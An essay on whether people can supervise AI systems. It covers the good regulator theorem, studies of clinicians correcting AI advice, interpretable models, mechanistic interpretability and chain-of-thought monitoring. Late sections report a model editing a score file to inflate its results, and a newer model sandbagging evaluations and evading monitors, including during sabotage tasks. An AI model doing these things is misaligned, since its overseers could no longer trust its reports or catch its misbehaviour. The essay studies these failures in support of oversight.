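A well-known theorem seems to require more of the operator than this arithmetic does. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that nobody can control a system well without a model of it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the result in a discussion of whether people could control highly advanced AI. If Conant and Ashby's title were literally true, an operator without a model of her system could not supervise it well.

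The theorem concerns a system whose state S varies at random, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the example of a thermostat. S is the outside temperature, R is the heating or cooling, and Z is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

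H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the probabilities spread out.

Suppose the regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions that lead to different outcomes. If it more often chose the action whose outcome is already more probable overall, the probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy would fall, so the regulator was not the best possible. In one of Harwood's examples, there are three equally likely states, and in one of them the regulator tosses a coin to choose its action. One outcome then occurs five times in six and another once in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the action that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy falls to zero.

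An optimal regulator may vary its action in a given state of the system, as long as the outcome is the same. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed action for each state. They call it a model of the system because it maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

Most people would expect more of a model than a fixed action for each state. Harwood points out that the action may be the same for every state, in which case the regulator carries no information about the system. He also repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that meets the entropy criterion by holding a room at 350°F with near certainty. John Wentworth calls the claim in the title "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators that are not models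 are equally successful, but say these are more complex than they need to be.

Conant and Ashby's theorem assumes a regulator that sees the system's state perfectly. In the surgeon's case, the state would have to include both the patient's true illness and the program's diagnosis. A surgeon who could see both would already know whether the diagnosis was wrong, which is what she needs to find out. She also has only two actions at this step, flagging the diagnosis or not, so a vast number of different states lead to the same action, and her rule can be far simpler than the program or the patient.

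Conant and Ashby point out that a regulator that reacts only to errors in the outcome can never be perfect, because an error has to occur before it acts. In their example, a cow's brain raises heat production after its blood has cooled, but sensors in its skin let it respond to cold air before that happens. A surgeon who doubts the program only after the patient deteriorates is likewise reacting to an error that has already affected the outcome.

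*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes the internal model principle of control theory, under which a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must, under certain conditions, contain a working copy of whatever generates them. For instance, a controller must be able to produce a 50-hertz oscillation to completely remove a steady 50-hertz hum. The principle applies only to perfect cancellation, and a surgeon who catches six errors in ten is still useful.

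*Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) changes the setting so that the regulator must store limited information before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If enough different tasks are possible, the best regulator that stores nothing superfluous must hold a real model of the system. Operators are in a similar position when they train before anyone knows which failure will occur, and this result is the best formal support for broad understanding. But it describes an ideal regulator and doesn't establish how much of the system a useful one must model.

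*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result by using a weaker definition of a model. Whenever a regulator keeps things within acceptable bounds, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently with what it senses. Those beliefs may be trivial, so the result also covers simple devices that work with no apparent model.

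None of these theorems compares the regulator's knowledge with the system's. Even the most demanding ones require the regulator only to have an accurate model of the behaviour that matters to the task, not to know more about it than the system does.

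## What experts catch in experiments

Researchers test whether people improve on a system's answers by giving them cases with known answers and comparing the scores of people working alone, the system alone, and people who see the system's output before they decide. If people with the system score highest, they have improved on it. If they score higher than people alone but lower than the system alone, the system has helped them, but they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting all its answers.

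### When people are better or worse than the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments of this kind published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers considered, 74 reported all three scores and met the review's other criteria. These 74 papers describe 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error or quality, so the team converted the results to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

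The average combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed both people and the AI when people did better alone (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI when the AI did better alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement the standard is about.

One of the experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI classified 73 per cent of hotel reviews correctly as genuine or fake, and was right about 73 per cent of bird pictures. People alone were right about 55 per cent of the reviews, little better than chance, and 69 per cent with the AI. With the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The joint error rate was therefore 10 per cent for birds and 31 per cent for reviews,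 compared with 27 per cent for the AI alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

These results are the best evidence for the task version of the standard, but nobody assigned people at random to be better or worse than their AI, so the two groups of experiments may differ in other ways. Results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Participants included doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online, and the type of participant made no significant difference to the result. A qualification is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether the person outperforms the system.

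The losses came mainly from decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed an average gain of 0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most life-critical supervision involves decisions. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was also too uncertain to rely on.

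### Later trials with language models

The collection ends in June 2023, before most trials of large language models, programs that generate text in response to a request. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested one of them, GPT-4, with 50 American doctors, 26 fully trained and 24 residents still training in their specialty. Each had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases taken from real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have already learned the answers. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 and their usual reference works, and the other half could use only the reference works.

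Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the suggested diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final choice and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had written, had a median score of 92 per cent.

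The doctors would probably have scored higher by submitting GPT-4's answers, but they may not have seen those answers, because they had to write their own questions to the program and 14 of the 50 had used such a program once at most. The doctors could have asked poor questions or dismissed good answers, and the trial did not separate the two explanations. Seniority made little difference, with an estimated gain of 0.5 points for fully trained doctors and 3 for residents, neither distinguishable from zero. Goh and his co-authors caution against using GPT-4 without a doctor on the strength of this result, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case.

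The result may not extend to other medical tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial, at the same three institutions, in which 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only the usual resources.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 members of the public to judge whether statements about events such as a car accident or an operation were true. The participants saw judgements from a fictitious AI, which was right 89 per cent of the time for one group and 54 per cent for the other, and they knew which rate applied to them. Earlier research had found that laypeople detect lies no better than chance and that police experience barely helps, so the participants were almost certainly less accurate than the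 better AI.

The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement receives a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but the people it guided scored only 0.76. The less accurate AI scored 0.54 alone and the people it guided scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no group without an AI, so it cannot show how much the advice helped.

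These participants departed from the AI's judgements, especially its accusations of lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved the more accurate AI's accusations an average of 17 points towards "truthful", and its judgements of truthfulness less than 3 points the other way. They also departed further from its accusations when it was more confident. Loconte and his co-authors relate this to people's tendency to assume honesty and to the social consequences of calling someone a liar. The participants overrode many good outputs, and warning them about automation bias would probably have made that worse.

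The most encouraging result comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AMIE, an experimental medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, on the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Subspecialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1 per cent of those made with AMIE and 24.3 per cent of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8 per cent of the assisted assessments and 37.4 per cent of the unassisted ones.

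The cardiologists also caught some of AMIE's mistakes. In 6.5 per cent of cases they reported invented or unsupported content (a hallucination) that was likely to matter clinically. AMIE once described an abnormality of the heart muscle that appeared in no imaging report, and corrected itself when a cardiologist asked about it. In another case, it mistook two differing measurements of the heart's pumping for a data error. The patient's chart showed that both were accurate, because the patient had received treatment between the tests. AMIE did not have the test dates, and it had only written reports, while the cardiologists could also see the original images. Like the consultant who knows what beta blockers do, the cardiologists could correct the system partly because they had information it lacked.

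But the cardiologists could only report the hallucinations they noticed, so the trial doesn't show what share they caught. It also compared assisted cardiologists with unassisted ones, so it doesn't show whether the assisted cardiologists improved on AMIE's own assessments.

### When the advice is wrong

An overall score mixes cases where the system was right with cases where it was wrong. Researchers can supply wrong advice on purpose to see how people respond to errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 breast X-rays. For each image, a supposed AI system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next, and the radiologist then assigned one. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

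*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the size of each group and says the very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years' experience. The last column below is the average of the two accuracy figures, weighted by how many of the 40 test images each covers.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
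|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. The two less experienced groups would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, and the very experienced readers would have scored about the same. Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, but more than doubled it when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the system gets right would miss the difference that matters most for supervision.

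Even so, very experienced readers chose the wrong category for more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. This figure doesn't measure automation bias alone, because a reader can reject a bad suggestion and still choose another wrong category, and some images may have been difficult anyway. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these readings with readings done without AI.

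A smaller eye-tracking study did make that comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read the same 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they used the AI. The cancers were the same both times, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop.

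This result is awkward for the task version of the standard. The readers could find most of these cancers without the AI, which had missed them all, so they clearly knew the task better than it did on these cases. But they used less of that knowledge when the AI was present. The study was small and, by design, included more AI errors than readers would meet in practice, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

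Researchers have since tested how wrong advice affects doctors trained to use AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with ChatGPT-4o. According to Sánchez, the 44 doctors who took part had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model's advice. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate and clinically significant errors in three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others.

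Wrong advice still misled some of the trained doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. The comparison group also received advice without planted errors in all six cases, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of correct advice. Doctors given wrong advice might have done no worse than doctors given none.

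Other work suggests that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its unaided level. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI.

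An operator who agrees with a wrong output may have reached the same wrong answer on her own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant analysed every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them, so the researchers could estimate how often doctors reached the assistant's wrong answer without seeing it.

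When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8 per cent where it was hidden. More than two thirds of the matches might have occurred even if the suggestion had been hidden, because the doctors and the assistant tended to make the same mistakes. The 17-point difference may reflect automation bias, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

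The doctors still benefited overall. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unassisted doctors had no reference works, and the study team had a link to the assistant's maker, so the gain could be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

Evidence from real practice is scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and about 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs. They apparently rejected it in the rest, a much better record than the radiologists'. One reason may be that a doctor can check the label directly against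 the printed trace. The comparison is loose, because the studies differ in almost every other respect.

### Noticing an error and changing the decision

Most of these studies record only the final answer, so their results don't show whether anyone noticed the errors that were left uncorrected. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, recorded noticing and correcting separately, though in a task where no lives were at risk. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects of quality, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

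The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with planted errors, each at least two points away from the original on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. The experts disagreed with the 26 valid planted errors 44 per cent of the time and with the AI's correct scores 10 per cent of the time. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, well below the surgeon's 1.9. If the surgeon had these rates but kept her accuracy on flagged cases, she would reduce errors only with a program that was wrong more than about 6 per cent of the time.

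These conditions were favourable in some ways. The experts had already scored each video themselves, the most laborious checking method Woods described, and the researchers had excluded errors that required knowledge from outside the video to detect. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off.

The experts' doubts had little effect on their own scores. On average, they rated their agreement with the AI at 2.73 out of five for planted errors and 3.85 for correct outputs. Yet they revised 21 per cent of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17 per cent after seeing a correct output. An expert whose own score was right should have kept it when the AI's was wrong, so the low revision rate isn't a failure in itself. But it does mean that an operator's stated doubts have to be measured separately from her final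 decisions.

Whether the expert or the system goes first probably matters. In this study the expert's own score stood unless she changed it, so doing nothing protected her from bad advice but also made her miss some good advice. With most life-critical tools, the system's output comes first and takes effect unless somebody objects. An operator equally reluctant to make changes would leave errors in place, even those she had noticed. The responsibility-authority bind that Woods described gives her another reason not to object.

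The experts' knowledge of the subject also limited what they could notice. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. Despite their teaching experience, all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched it alone, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system identified the mistake.

### How far expertise protects

In several studies, people with more expertise followed wrong advice less often. Besides the mammography results, the review that cites the study of 223 professionals reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong outputs. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which residents at the higher of two training levels had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those at the lower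 level. The simulation involved only about 20 residents, who read written descriptions instead of images, so the size of that effect is doubtful. No study here found that expertise stopped people from following wrong advice altogether.

The artificial conditions could bias these results in either direction. Wrong suggestions made up 30 per cent of the mammography test set and half of the cases for one group in the ChatGPT-4o trial, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Frequent errors may make people more alert, in which case real operators would catch a smaller share. But no patient depended on the answers, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work. A convincing estimate would require planting errors at realistic rates during real shifts, which would be ethically difficult.

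Large trials in practice show that experts can work well with AI. Sánchez reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of having two radiologists read each image. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The trial did not measure whether radiologists using AI did better than the AI alone, or how many of its errors they caught.

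Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most where its output is easy to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an X-ray in seconds, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose may take as much reasoning as making one. The hypothesis would fit both the screening trial and the disappointing GPT-4 result, but the eye-tracking study points to an exception, because when the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist has no mark to check.

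Stronger models have also replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o since these experiments, and a system that improves can become better than experts who once outperformed it. If the pattern that Vaccaro and her co-authors found holds, the experts' checks would then be more likely to lower the system's accuracy than to raise it. The remaining errors may be harder to catch than the planted ones, since researchers tend to choose errors that a careful person could recognise.

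The experiments therefore only partly support the task version of the standard. People who are better at a task than the system usually improve on its results, and people who are worse usually do not, although in principle a weaker person could help by doubting the system when it is wrong. But a better person may still miss a particular error, as the breast-screening readers showed. A hospital that wants to rely on its experts would have to test them with the system in use, and count both the errors they correct and the correct answers they change to wrong ones.

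## How much of a learned model can be understood

In most of these experiments, experts judged a system's outputs without seeing the calculation behind them. Studying the model beforehand might help them catch more errors, but how much they could learn depends on the model's form. Some learned models are simple enough that anyone can follow the whole calculation. With the largest neural networks, even the developers understand only fragments of it.

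### Models that a person can read

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a score that estimates the risk that police will arrest a released prisoner within three years. A learning algorithm chose its five terms and their points from data. A person gets one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for prior arrests under local ordinances, and one for being 18 to 24 on release. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point. The risks that Rudin lists for each total s follow the formula

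risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s)).

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which means a risk of 26.9 per cent.

A judge can do this sum by hand and find a wrong entry. She can also see that the score leaves out how serious the current offence is, and allow for that herself. Rudin compares such scores with COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, which has more than 130 inputs and a secret formula. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the offence too, but many judges may not know this. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks get each item wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of 130-item forms contain an error, compared with about 5 per cent of five-item forms.

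A generalised additive model (GAM) also adds up separate contributions, but uses curves instead of points:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which the contributions add up. Each curve f shows how one input raises or lowers the risk, so a doctor can inspect it as a graph.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why such graphs matter with a case from the mid-1990s. Researchers were comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same kind of data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

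Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A program that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied them the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, a network might have rated them as low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

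Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors trained an additive model on one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. The asthma pattern appeared again, and an expert could delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the team suspected had the same cause. Another graph showed that no patient had a heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the data recorded every normal rate as zero.

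An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the asthma error. The asthma patients in the test data came from the same records and had received the same intensive treatment, so rating them as low risk counted as correct. Fixing the error could even have lowered the measured accuracy. The case is strong evidence for the workings version of the standard, but besides reading the model, somebody had to know enough medicine to see that the rule was dangerous and enough about hospitals to explain it.

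In a lecture two years later, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients that scored very well on test data. He said it was not safe to use, because a "human expert MUST be able to understand and edit model before use". This is close to the standard, but it sets a fixed requirement that the expert understand the model well enough to edit it, rather than comparing the expert with the model.

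### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She calls it a myth that they must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful inputs such as ages and test results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved the predictions much more.

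Caruana and his co-authors found a similar pattern in two medical tasks. The table shows how well each model ranked patients by risk, measured by AUC, as in the lie-detection study (higher is better).

| Model | Can a person read it? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs of inputs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
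| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable models lost no accuracy for pneumonia and almost none for readmission. A wider comparison gives a similar result for tabular data (data arranged like a spreadsheet). In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time.

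Opaque models lead some rankings. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, neural networks and large collections of decision trees take the top places. But the benchmark ranks methods by Elo rating, which reflects how often one method beats another, so a method can rank highly even if its winning margins are too small to matter to a hospital.

Interpretable models lose more accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs perform worse on such data. Images are an extreme case, because the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about whether a scan contains a tumour. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims that researchers have nevertheless built interpretable neural networks for images without losing accuracy. But Rudin herself says that interpretability is much harder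 to define for images. For instance, a network might compare a scan with stored examples, and a doctor could look at the examples but not follow how the network measured the similarity.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* also considers the choice between an accurate but opaque robotic surgeon and a less accurate human one. It says the choice will be moot once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon, but patients would still face it until then.

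A readable form does not guarantee that a model can be understood either. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, asked in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) whether a system with 100,000 logical rules is still transparent. There is no agreed scale for measuring this. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and had to use stand-ins for interpretability, such as the size of a decision tree. They also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

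Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. Either rule would affect many tools that use patient records, but both are weaker than the standard because they would still allow an opaque model that was more accurate than the interpretable ones.

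### Explanations produced afterwards

Developers who keep an opaque model often add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. A common kind is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. One widely used method relies on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The method starts from a baseline patient, changes the inputs to the real patient's values one at a time, and records how much each change moves the output. It then averages each input's effect over every possible order of changes.

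Suppose two invented sepsis alarms each use two signs, a raised pulse and low blood pressure, and sound when the risk passes 0.6.

| Signs present | Risk from alarm A | Risk from alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Raised pulse only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For a patient with both signs, each alarm gives 0.9, which is 0.8 above the baseline. In alarm A, the pulse adds nothing if it changes first and 0.4 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 0.2. Blood pressure adds 0.4 if it changes first and 0.8 if it changes second, so its share is 0.6. In alarm B, the pulse adds 0.2 and blood pressure adds 0.6 in either order, so the two alarms get identical explanations.

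Suppose a second patient takes beta blockers and his pulse stays normal. Alarm A gives 0.5 and stays silent, while alarm B gives 0.7 and sounds. A nurse who had studied the explanation for the first patient could not have predicted this, even though every number in it was correct.

Calculating the attribution more carefully cannot remove this limit. A model with n yes-or-no inputs can give a different output for each of 2ⁿ combinations, but an attribution contains only n numbers. With 46 inputs, that is 46 numbers for about 70 trillion combinations. Many different models must share the same attribution for a given patient, so some of them will respond differently when an input changes. An additive model avoids the problem if the user knows it is additive, because each input's contribution stays the same whatever the other inputs are.

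For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output. Rudin describes a network's maps for a photograph of a dog, where the map of evidence for a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the map of evidence for a transverse flute. The maps showed which part of the image the network used, but not how. Publishing only the map for the correct answer would hide this. A simple test is therefore to compare the maps for right and wrong answers. Another is to scramble the network's parameters and see whether the map changes. If it barely changes, it depends little on what the network learned.

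Another kind of explanation is a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, users cannot tell which 10 per cent of cases it gets wrong. It can also arrive at the same output as the original in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simple model could have used race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated without it.

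Rudin's criticism shows that people should not treat such explanations as the model's actual calculation, but they can still use them to find faults. Her example is a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up the word "portable", printed on images from a certain type of machine. She says that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. A saliency map that highlights a printed word gives a developer good reason to investigate, even if it leaves out the rest of the calculation.

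### Looking inside neural networks

Developers can print every number in a neural network, but the numbers have no labels. The network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out which parts of a network compute what.

Researchers in this field look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular bridge or a part of speech. One method, sparse dictionary learning, approximates the activations h as a sum

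h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ,

where each d is a pattern from a large learned dictionary and almost all of the strengths a are zero for any one input. Someone then has to label each pattern, often by reading the texts that activate it most. A circuit is a chain of features in which some activate others and eventually affect the output. Researchers can draw such chains for a specific input as an attribution graph.

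Finding a pattern does not prove that the network uses it, so researchers also alter it and check whether the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with a new method, the Jacobian lens, on Anthropic's Claude models. The lens calculates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, at the current word and all later ones. It averages these effects over a thousand texts:

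J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

Applied to new activations, J gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce at some point. These words often name intermediate steps that don't appear in the text. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list contained "spider". The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the pattern was part of the calculation.

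Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says these patterns hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the patterns, multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. The lens therefore reveals little about some of the abilities people use most. If a medical answer came from practised recall rather than step-by-step reasoning, the lens might show a developer nothing useful.

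The figure of a tenth also measures activity, not the share of behaviour that researchers can explain. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens's output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Some word lists in the later layers also make no sense, and the team has not systematically measured how often this happens. The lens names only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate to each other. A doctor who saw a list with "drug", "allergy" and "safe" could not tell from it whether the model had connected the drug with the allergy.

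The team also reports that it cannot predict which tasks will use these patterns, and does not know what causes a concept to enter them or how they vary with a model's size. It does not claim that the lens is enough for monitoring, because a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might bypass it. More generally, researchers have not settled what the basic units are. For example, they can describe how a language model tracks its position in a line of text either as many separate features or as movement along one continuous curve.

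These results are still an advance on treating the model as a black box. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model edited a score file to make its results look better, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. A developer could use such a signal to choose which cases to examine, but it reveals far less than a five-term score, where a judge can follow the complete calculation.

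### The reasoning that models write down

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than activations, and developers have people and other programs check it for signs of misbehaviour. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI has since found that chain-of-thought monitoring became less reliable in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, published on 3 September, says the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors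 during sabotage tasks. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack, calls the overall change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to hide its behaviour. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that the model was hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the comparison shows that a more capable model can be harder to monitor, so developers cannot assume that access to written reasoning will improve with each release.

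Gurnee and colleagues show how a model's text can leave out what is happening inside it. They made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer with an option it had earlier ranked lower. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option. The text was an ordinary answer, not a chain of thought, but the result is a reason to treat a model's written account of itself as another output that may be wrong.

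### What testing can reveal

People can also learn about a model by running it on many cases and recording where it fails. This works for any kind of model and needs no access to its internals. A hospital could divide its test cases by age, illness and type of scanner, then compare the error rates. The nurse who noticed that the sepsis alarm didn't go off for heart patients had done something similar from memory.

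Such a map is reliable only for conditions like those in the test. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She cites an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a vision program to classify it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. In another case, a driverless shuttle collided with a slowly reversing lorry. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle could not reverse.

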